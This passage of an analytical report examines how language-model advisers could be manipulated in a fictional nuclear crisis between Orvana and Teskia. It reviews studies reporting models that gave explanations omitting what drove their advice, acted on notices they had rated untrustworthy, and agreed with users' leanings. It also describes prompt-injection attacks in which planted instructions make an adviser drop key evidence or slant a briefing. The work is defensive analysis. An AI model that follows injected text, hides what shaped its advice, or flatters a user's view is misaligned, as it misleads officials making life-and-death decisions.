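A smaller survey experiment resembled a nuclear crisis much more closely. It put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Each participant went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to review 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the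 first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that appeared to come from a language model trained on military data. In the last crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Chose to strike in the last crisis |
| --- | --- |
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
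| AI had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

The result is notable, but it comes from an undergraduate project with small groups. The percentages are consistent with 11 strikes among 35 people with the reliable AI and 3 among 34 with no AI. If those counts are right, the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. Real staff would have more time and far more to lose, which might make them more careful, but they might also have relied on the system for years instead of for four short exercises.

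The same project ran the test on two very old models, ten times per condition. In the last crisis, GPT-4 never launched without the AI assessment, but it launched in four of ten runs after reading a reliable AI's assessment. GPT-3.5's launches rose from zero to nine. In five of those nine runs, its explanation described the indicators as alarming and did not mention the assessment. An officer who asks an adviser for its reasons could likewise get an answer that sounds complete but omits the item that influenced the advice.

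Military training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. (The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.)

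This is encouraging, though cadets are students, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets also changed their answers more often when their helper had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it had not (4.6%). Trusting a well-tested helper more is a sensible guard against ordinary errors, but an adviser's record on ordinary documents doesn't show how it handles a report written to mislead it. Teskia could therefore benefit from trust that was justified by the adviser's record.

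The mistake was also easier to notice in these experiments than it would be in Orvana. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves. In the Petrov-style experiment, participants had all 25 indicators in front of them. A president who reads that Teskia is fuelling missiles has no comparable evidence to check the claim against. If a planted report has shaped the whole briefing, she may see no contrary evidence and can be misled even without automation bias.

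### Too little trust

Officials can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 45.1%. They conclude that distrust was much more common than automation bias.

The number of rounds casts doubt on that conclusion. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which suggests roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with advice. If so, it would count a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, as having rejected correct advice. The 44% figure for distrust is therefore probably too high, perhaps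 by a lot.

However, distrusting a system's output can be deadly. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Some evidence suggests that experts would question an AI adviser instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. *Is AI the Future of National Security?* (Chivvis, 2024) introduces a crisis exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, in which experts were offered an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which organised the exercise, the experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with more traditional sources.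 The organisers concluded that AI might slow a decision down, because leaders would have to spend time weighing and authenticating its output.

This makes blind obedience look less likely, at least when an adviser is new. But the participants were workshop experts rather than serving leaders, and they had no working system whose advice they could follow or reject. Their questions were also about the machine. Asking why the adviser reached a conclusion might expose bad reasoning, but reasoning from fabricated evidence can be sound. An accurate explanation of the advice would cite a report of fuel lorries at Halm, and someone would still have to question that report to notice the manipulation.

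The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop closer to the nuclear case, using a prototype simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers took part and discussed how ambiguity, group dynamics and machine outputs affected their judgement. Such discussions can help researchers decide what to test, but they can't establish how often staff would catch a planted claim.

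If Teskia were planning a real attack, it would benefit from distrust among Orvana's staff. It could plant a few crude forgeries for them to find shortly beforehand, giving them good reason to suspect a true report of fuelled launchers when it arrived. In the Petrov-style experiment, a single bad failure removed any measurable effect of the AI's advice, which was fortunate because the final warning was wrong. The experiment did not include a true warning from an AI that had failed before, so it can't show whether people would have ignored that too.

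### Scenarios that make intent look certain

Some of the concern about AI in nuclear crises is about systems that generate scenarios as well as summaries. Such a system can turn a few ambiguous facts into a complete story about what the other side intends, how the crisis will unfold, and how likely each outcome is. An exercise, a bluff and an attack might all begin with lorries entering Halm. Once the screen shows "74% chance of attack", with a map of the missiles' paths, an analyst who says it could be an exercise may sound indecisive. Repeated scenarios of nuclear war may also make planning for one seem more normal.

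The two sides could then react to each other's forecasts. If Orvana raised its alert, Teskia's own system might treat this as preparation for a strike, and Teskia's response could push Orvana's estimate higher. A planted report could start this process even if it were believed only briefly, because the real movements of both armies would soon replace it as evidence.

The Petrov-style experiment supports part of this argument. A written assessment with a figure of 67% led some people to act against all the other evidence they had, though more than two-thirds of those who received it still did not strike. No participants received the same assessment from a human expert, so the experiment doesn't show that people deferred to the machine because it was a machine.

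The aircraft experiments suggest that whether advice comes from an AI or a human matters less than the argument implies. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the nine-country survey, people followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI. Any adviser who seems competent and confident may have much the same effect. A model's percentages still deserve particular suspicion, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody can check whether events forecast at 74% happen 74% of the time.

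No one has tested the feedback between two governments with human staffs. Published illustrations include fictional crises written partly with ChatGPT. These stories can explain the idea but aren't evidence for it. Supporters of AI advisers point out that the same technology could suggest innocent explanations for Teskia's behaviour, or help Orvana's president imagine what Teskia's leaders fear.

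### Overload and psychological blind spots

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Herbert Lin, who asked about the GPT screens, make a broader argument in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They warn that current AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information, speeding up escalation and amplifying blind spots in human thinking.

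Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* summarises the pair's earlier work on two such blind spots. Psychic numbing means feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims, so 200,000 deaths may hardly seem worse than 100,000. The prominence effect is people's tendency to choose whatever serves the most easily defended goal, such as national security, even when they say they care just as much about sparing civilians. The summary suggests this effect probably influenced the US decisions to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also warns that social media spreads unchecked information quickly during a crisis.

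The evidence on overload is mixed. Orvana's staff use an adviser because they already have 33 hours of reading a day, and one page is less overwhelming than 1,000 documents. The Carnegie exercise supports Slovic and Lin to the extent that the AI's output gave the experts more to examine, but the experts responded by asking questions rather than giving up. In the nine-country survey, harder rounds made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice, a modest increase. Time limits and hidden parts of the aircraft made those rounds harder, and these are only loosely similar to having too much to read.

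None of the experiments tested whether AI makes the two blind spots worse. The aircraft task involved no casualties, and the Petrov-style experiment did not compare decisions with different expected death tolls. This part of the argument therefore relies on research on people making decisions without an AI adviser.

If it is right, an adversary who wanted a war could manipulate a briefing without adding a false statement. An injected instruction might lead the adviser to describe the threat to Orvana in detail and mention the deaths in Teskia only as a number near the end. A president who already thinks of security first would probably not notice anything odd about the briefing.

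### An adviser that agrees with its user

An official who suspects something is wrong may ask the language model, but its answer can depend on how he words the question. In the hospital-price experiment, for example, several models' estimates moved towards what the user hoped to find. An official who asks "So they are fuelling the missiles, then?" may get confirmation. If he asks what could be wrong with the fuelling report, he may get a list of good objections, but he is unlikely to ask that unless he already doubts the report.

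The adviser's tendency to agree could make a successful deception harder to undo. If Teskia has already convinced the officer and the adviser agrees with him, the president hears the same conclusion from both, although the adviser is partly repeating the officer's view. The same tendency would also give an officer who wrongly suspected a true report more reasons to dismiss it.

The experiments on automation bias could not detect the effect of advice tailored to what a person already believed, because their advice was prepared beforehand and was the same whatever the person thought. The aircraft studies also looked for people who changed their answers. Someone who started with a wrong answer and kept it after receiving matching advice would not have counted as a case of automation bias.

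## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

Officials will probably miss some manipulated advice, so Orvana needs safeguards that work before a briefing reaches them. Defences against planted instructions do almost nothing to stop false reports, so the adviser would need separate protection from those. Nearly every safeguard has a drawback, usually that it takes time or blocks some genuine information.

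### Training a model to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the kinds of text a model receives by priority. OpenAI puts its own instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and finally text that a tool returns, such as a search result. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking. Each training task paired a high-priority rule, such as an instruction not to reveal a PIN, with a lower-priority message from an attacker. A second model wrote the attacks, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini's answer followed the rule.

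Across 16 tests, training raised the average rate of obeying the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model, training raised the rate from 63.8% to 88.2%. But the model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score also dropped a little.

It isn't clear how far this would protect a briefing. Guo and colleagues used a program to do the marking, so they left out tasks in which success is a matter of opinion. A briefing is such a task, because people can disagree about whether it gives report 614 enough weight. Their hierarchy also settles only conflicts, and by their definition a model follows a low-priority instruction whenever it is compatible with everything above it. If nobody had told Orvana's adviser to include contrary evidence, a planted request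 to leave some out might not conflict with anything. The developers could address this with a standing rule that documents never direct the adviser's work.

Such a rule would also make the adviser ignore a genuine recall notice, which it should obey. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) offers a way around this problem. A system's designers can give authority to a particular tool, such as one that checks permissions, but a document can't gain authority through its own text. Orvana could have ordinary software verify who sent a recall notice and pass the result through a channel that the adviser is instructed to obey. A forged notice in the document store would then carry no authority.

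### Marking and screening untrusted text

Developers can also mark untrusted text, for example by enclosing it in tags. This makes injection harder, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). But the choice of label matters. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes cases in which presenting text as a tool's output reversed the intended hierarchy. One possible reason is that t`outputs` are usually right in training, where a search result is often more accurate about the world than the user is. A model may need separate labels for whether to believe a text and whether to obey it.

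Screening means checking documents for planted instructions before the model reads them. David C warns against relying on lists of suspicious phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He also recommends keeping detailed logs, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. However, Teskia could refine its attack on a commercial model, where Orvana would not see those attempts.

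Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. *CARI* (2026) cautions that attackers may still be able to bypass a defence that looks effective against a fixed set of attacks.

### Keeping documents away from the controls

Another approach is to limit what injections can do when they succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes a design by Simon Willison that uses two models. One plans the work and operates the tools without reading untrusted text directly. The second model reads that text and can only return values, such as a date or a summary. In a system called CaMeL, which builds on this design, the planning model writes a short program that ordinary software then runs. If Orvana's adviser worked this way, the program might search for Halm, look up past exercises and draft an answer. Text in the retrieved documents could not add a step to the program,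 such as deleting a file.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that, on a standard test of agents, CaMeL was much more secure than marking text or restricting tools, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Some designs label each piece of data with its origin and keep untrusted data away from sensitive actions. Garby warns that designers often relax these guarantees to keep systems usable, so reviewers need to examine what they relaxed.

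A simpler rule is to give a model reading someone's text no more permissions than that person has. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes an acknowledgement that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The limit could be less of a problem for a model that only gives advice in a crisis than for most agents, because it doesn't need to send messages or change files.

An adviser can do harm through its text alone. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL does not inspect the final output, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction to the person reading it. A slanted summary could reach the reader for the same reason. The model that reads the 20 passages about Halm would still receive the Teskian item alongside report 614, and might follow an instruction to leave the report out.

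Orvana could have that model read one document at a time and fill in a fixed form with who saw what, where and when. An instruction in Teskia's statement could spoil the form for that statement but not the one for report 614. The adviser would lose anything that can be seen only by comparing documents, and anything the form had no box for, such as the cousin's "I think". Whichever model wrote the briefing from the forms would still read some words that Teskia had influenced.

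Even perfect separation would not block the false claim about lorries, because these designs restrict what a document can make the system do but do not check whether the document is true.

### Keeping the source attached to the claim

The most useful safeguard against fabricated evidence may be to keep each claim together with the information needed to judge it. When software splits report 614 into passages, it can copy the source's details, the warning about exaggeration and the analyst's objection onto every passage. Retrieval then can't return the passage about the lorries without those notes. But the notes leave less room for other passages. If each 100-word passage carried 50 words of notes, a context that used to hold 20 passages would hold 13.

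Intelligence services also grade their sources. NATO's system gives the source a letter from A to F for reliability and the information a number from 1 to 6 for credibility, so it can record a doubtful story from a reliable source. Reading all 1,000 documents to grade them would take Orvana's staff the 33 hours that the adviser was supposed to save. It would be more practical for the agency that writes a report to grade it, and for staff to grade news outlets in advance. But in May 2025 established Indian broadcasters reported a naval attack that never happened, and a good grade for the outlet would have made that story look more credible.

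A model may also fail to use the grades. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested almost always identified the observer with the better record, but never changed its choice as a result. Orvana could instead use ordinary software to cap the briefing's rating of any claim with a single origin at "low confidence". Planted text could not change this rule. But the cap would also have limited Ashraf Marwan's correct warning the night before the 1973 war to "low confidence".

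Checking whether reports share an origin also requires records. Orvana could give the cousin's story a code number when it first arrives and ask allies to include that number in any report based on it. Software could then count the four reports about fuel at Halm as one, which in the earlier calculation lowered the chance of a launch from 81% to 14%. Allies would not have to name anyone, but the code would reveal when two governments relied on the same person, and some would refuse to use it. The code would also fail to link reports from a source who told two agencies the same story separately.

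Staff can also compare a claim with sources the adversary can't tamper with, such as Orvana's own satellites, or telephone the officer who filed the report. Teskia could still send real lorries to Halm for the satellites to photograph, though that takes more effort than inventing them. It may also be hours before a satellite passes over.

A quicker test is to run the adviser twice, once with everything and once without the 480 documents from places where Teskia can publish. If the recommendation changes, it depends on material that an adversary could have written. The material may still be true, because a truthful post by someone living near Halm would also be among the 480.

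### Gaps in checking open sources

Researchers have paid much more attention to gathering open-source intelligence with AI than to checking it. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies. Fourteen dealt mainly with collection and 12 with analysis, but only six with verification. None proposed a complete system that compared sources, tracked provenance and looked for hostile content. The studies of AI agents tested them only in benign conditions, and none measured whether human review worked.

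Open sources also contain plenty of false material that Teskia did not plant. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study of 1.96 million posts from professional open-source intelligence communities on Twitter, which found that about 9% of the content was misinformation. If the same share applied to the 380 items of news, social media and satellite notes that Orvana receives daily, about 34 of them would be false.

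Expert readers may not catch the planted items either. In another study in the review, ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks, judged fake reports true about as often as authentic ones. The sample was very small, but the fakes came from GPT-2, a 2019 model that writes far less convincingly than current ones.

Palmieri and colleagues conclude that models should help to collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verifying it. That seems sensible, but they found no evidence on how well analysts would verify the material. They chose the studies partly by expert judgement and could review only public work, so they may have missed better systems that intelligence agencies keep secret.

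### Acting on information that a model distrusts

A model might recognise a doubtful report and act on it anyway. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Logistics notices, such as a changed time or place, made up 117 of them, and the other 79 asked for passwords or payments. Each false notice had a genuine counterpart from the same organisation.

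The models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. They then received a user's request to act on it and simulated tools for doing so. Kanaan and colleagues counted a harmful action when a model made a complete tool call that carried out the false notice. They repeated the test with a short warning about misinformation. The second column below covers notices the model had rated 3 or lower.

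| Model | Harmful actions on notices it distrusted | All harmful actions, before and after the warning | Legitimate actions, before and after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67% | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 27% | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

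The models carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests they had just rated untrustworthy. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the false logistics notices, which it had given an average rating of only 1.70. The logistics notices are the closest match to report 614 because the models could not check many of their claims.

The warning cut Gemini's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the rate of legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. The model became more selective as well as more reluctant to act, since the ratio of legitimate to harmful actions rose from about three to about seven. Whether the warning is worth using depends on how common false notices are. With 100 false and 100 genuine notices, it would prevent 22 harmful actions and lose 41 legitimate ones. With five false and 995 genuine, it would prevent about one and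 lose about 408. The warnings that Wan and colleagues tested on MisBelief may have a similar drawback.

Kanaan and colleagues found that asking for a credibility rating was itself a safeguard, since harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the question was left out. The question would be easy to add to a crisis adviser, although the trial in *ConflictScore* found almost no benefit from having a model assess its documents first. Adding worked examples of misinformation to the warning did not make it more effective. Adding obvious signs of a scam to the notices lowered their ratings by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

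Further training had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models to refuse 249 false notices and carry out 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. The rate of harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 27.3% for Llama and from 86.8% to 15.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama carried out nearly as many legitimate requests as before, but Gemma carried out only 83.9%, down from 97.5%. Much of the protection disappeared without the rating question, with harmful actions at 43.8% for Gemma and 70.9% for Llama, though Llama's results varied widely between training runs.

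These rates shouldn't be applied to a crisis adviser. Four of the five models were small, the subjects were civilian, and an action counted as harmful even if the model warned the user about it. The users also asked for the action directly. When they only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and legitimate ones fell by a similar proportion.

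A model can also accept false claims without changing its advice, as GPT-5 did in MisBelief. Orvana's testers would therefore have to measure what the adviser recommends.

### Screening a day's documents

Suppose Teskia plants five false reports among Orvana's 1,000 documents on day 4, and a screening program performs very well, catching 90% of planted documents and wrongly flagging 5% of genuine ones.

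| | Planted | Genuine | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | about 54 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 945.25 | about 946 |

Only about 8% of the 54 flagged documents are planted, and the rest are false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. If the program catches each planted report independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that it misses at least one.

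Real programs might do much worse. The programs in Loconte, Festor and colleagues' review of lie detection were right 74.4% of the time on average. A screen with that accuracy on both planted and genuine documents would flag about 258 a day, and fewer than four of those would be planted.

One person could read the 54 flagged documents in under two hours, but checking them properly would take 18 hours at 20 minutes each. Staff in a crisis might be tempted to discard them all instead.

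This screening would discard about 50 genuine documents a day. If the errors were random, other reports would often contain the same information. But a screen is likely to reject alarming, unusual and unconfirmed claims most often, and the first true warning of an attack would also fit that description.

In the scenario where Teskia's attack is real, there might be only three early signs of it, each in an independent report. If the screen flags 40% of such reports, it would remove at least one of the three 78% of the time and exactly two 29% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions, all three reports together would raise the estimated chance of an attack to 59%, but one alone would raise it only to 14%, and the president might decide to wait.

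Keeping every flagged report would also be risky if the exercise is genuine, because a planted one might persuade her to raise the alert and frighten Teskia. Staff should therefore check each flagged report, and until they have, the briefing can include it marked as unverified. To choose which of the 54 to check first, they could rerun the adviser without the flagged documents and see which omissions change its recommendation. If only six matter to the question about Halm, checking them takes two hours.

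### Second opinions

A separate human team could assess the crisis without seeing the adviser's output. At the reading speed assumed earlier, five people could read all 1,000 documents in one shift, though each would see only a fifth of them. A government could afford this, but the team has to record its estimate before it sees the adviser's, or it may adjust its own to match.

Suppose a planted report misled the adviser and the team 30% of the time each. If their mistakes were independent, it would mislead both only 9% of the time, and they would disagree 42% of the time. In practice their mistakes would overlap more, because both would read report 614. When they disagreed, the president would know that something needed checking, but not which assessment to believe.

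Using several models may expose an injected instruction that works on only one of them, but it adds little protection against fabricated evidence if all the models read the same false report. Orvana would probably gain more from giving two copies of one model different sources.

### Exercises and rules for withdrawal

Orvana could also run exercises with planted material to find out how often its staff notice it. The exercises need to include true alarming reports, or staff will learn to disbelieve every alarming report. The exercises should run on a separate copy of the system, because an invented report that got into the adviser's stored memory could turn up in a real briefing months later.

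The staff would also need rules, written before any crisis, for withdrawing the adviser during one. Finding an injected instruction in the document store would be an obvious reason to switch it off. But if Orvana always did so, Teskia could plant an instruction meant to be found and leave the staff without the adviser during a crisis.

A partial withdrawal would be harder to exploit. Staff could cut off the affected feed, clear the adviser's saved notes and continue with Orvana's own reports. They would also need to recall any briefing that used the suspect material, which is possible only if someone has recorded which documents each briefing used. If staff never practise working without the adviser, withdrawing it may be slower and more dangerous than the rules assume.

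### Testing and review before a crisis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes standard tests for AI used in US nuclear command systems and warhead maintenance. The tests would measure how often a model makes things up when given realistic data, some of it secret. They would also examine how the system performs with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate known attacks to see how the system and its operators behave together. US Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply the framework.

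Testing people and software together is a strength of the proposal. But its categories might not cover a forged report, because a model that repeats a forgery hasn't invented anything and nobody has tampered with the system. The proposal names hidden instructions and corrupted training data as threats, and its simulated attacks would have to include false documents too. Tests of known attacks also can't show how the system would handle a new one.

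The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which followed a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, sets out further options. One is a "firebreak", under which a tool introduced for a supporting task can't be used for more sensitive decisions without new tests, review and authorisation. This matters for language models because they can be used for those decisions without any new software. An officer using a search assistant to find reports about Halm can next ask it what the president should do.

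The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends independent, periodic fail-safe reviews, which examine whether nuclear and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI weakens assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can validate them adequately. A review that covered related systems could examine the office chatbots whose summaries end up in intelligence reports.

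A language-model adviser can change between reviews if its supplier updates the model or the staff add a news feed. Orvana could repeat the tests after every change, but this would delay the updates that make models more resistant to prompt injection.

### Should governments keep such advisers out?

David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". A nuclear crisis may well be such a case. Participants in the Federation's meeting thought that AI support for decisions could present extreme risks. One panellist argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy between people leaves time for restraint. Speed is the main thing a language-model adviser offers, and no public study shows that such an adviser improves nuclear decisions. Until one does, a government that waits to adopt one gives up little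 benefit that it can be sure of.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, argued the other side in a background paper for the same meeting. Leaders have had aids to nuclear decisions since the nuclear age began. The US President has a binder of reference material, the Black Book, and can already ask staff for any other information. Long asks whether putting the same material on a tablet, or linking it to databases, would fundamentally change a decision. He thinks each step from the binder to an interactive adviser could be reasonable, but that each calls for considerable caution and probably brings more risk than the last.

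The comparison leaves out the important fact that Teskia writes some of what Orvana's adviser reads. A government's own staff write the binder in advance, and an adversary can't add a page to it.

Banning the adviser would still leave staff with the same documents, including the deceptive ones. Staff who can't read everything may skip a true warning, and the failures in Moscow and Israel happened without any language model. A ban also wouldn't cover text from office chatbots, so Orvana would still need records of where text came from and a rule on disclosing the use of AI.

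Orvana could also let a model find and translate documents, match sources against a list of known fabricators and trace reports to a common origin, while people alone assess what Teskia intends and decide what to do about it. This would still save much of the time. But a model that chooses what people read can still mislead them by leaving something out. If a reader spent 40 minutes a day on 20 documents picked at random from those the model had passed over, the chance of finding any particular missing report would be only about 2%. A word search for "Halm" would find report 614 at once, without using a model, if somebody thought to run it.
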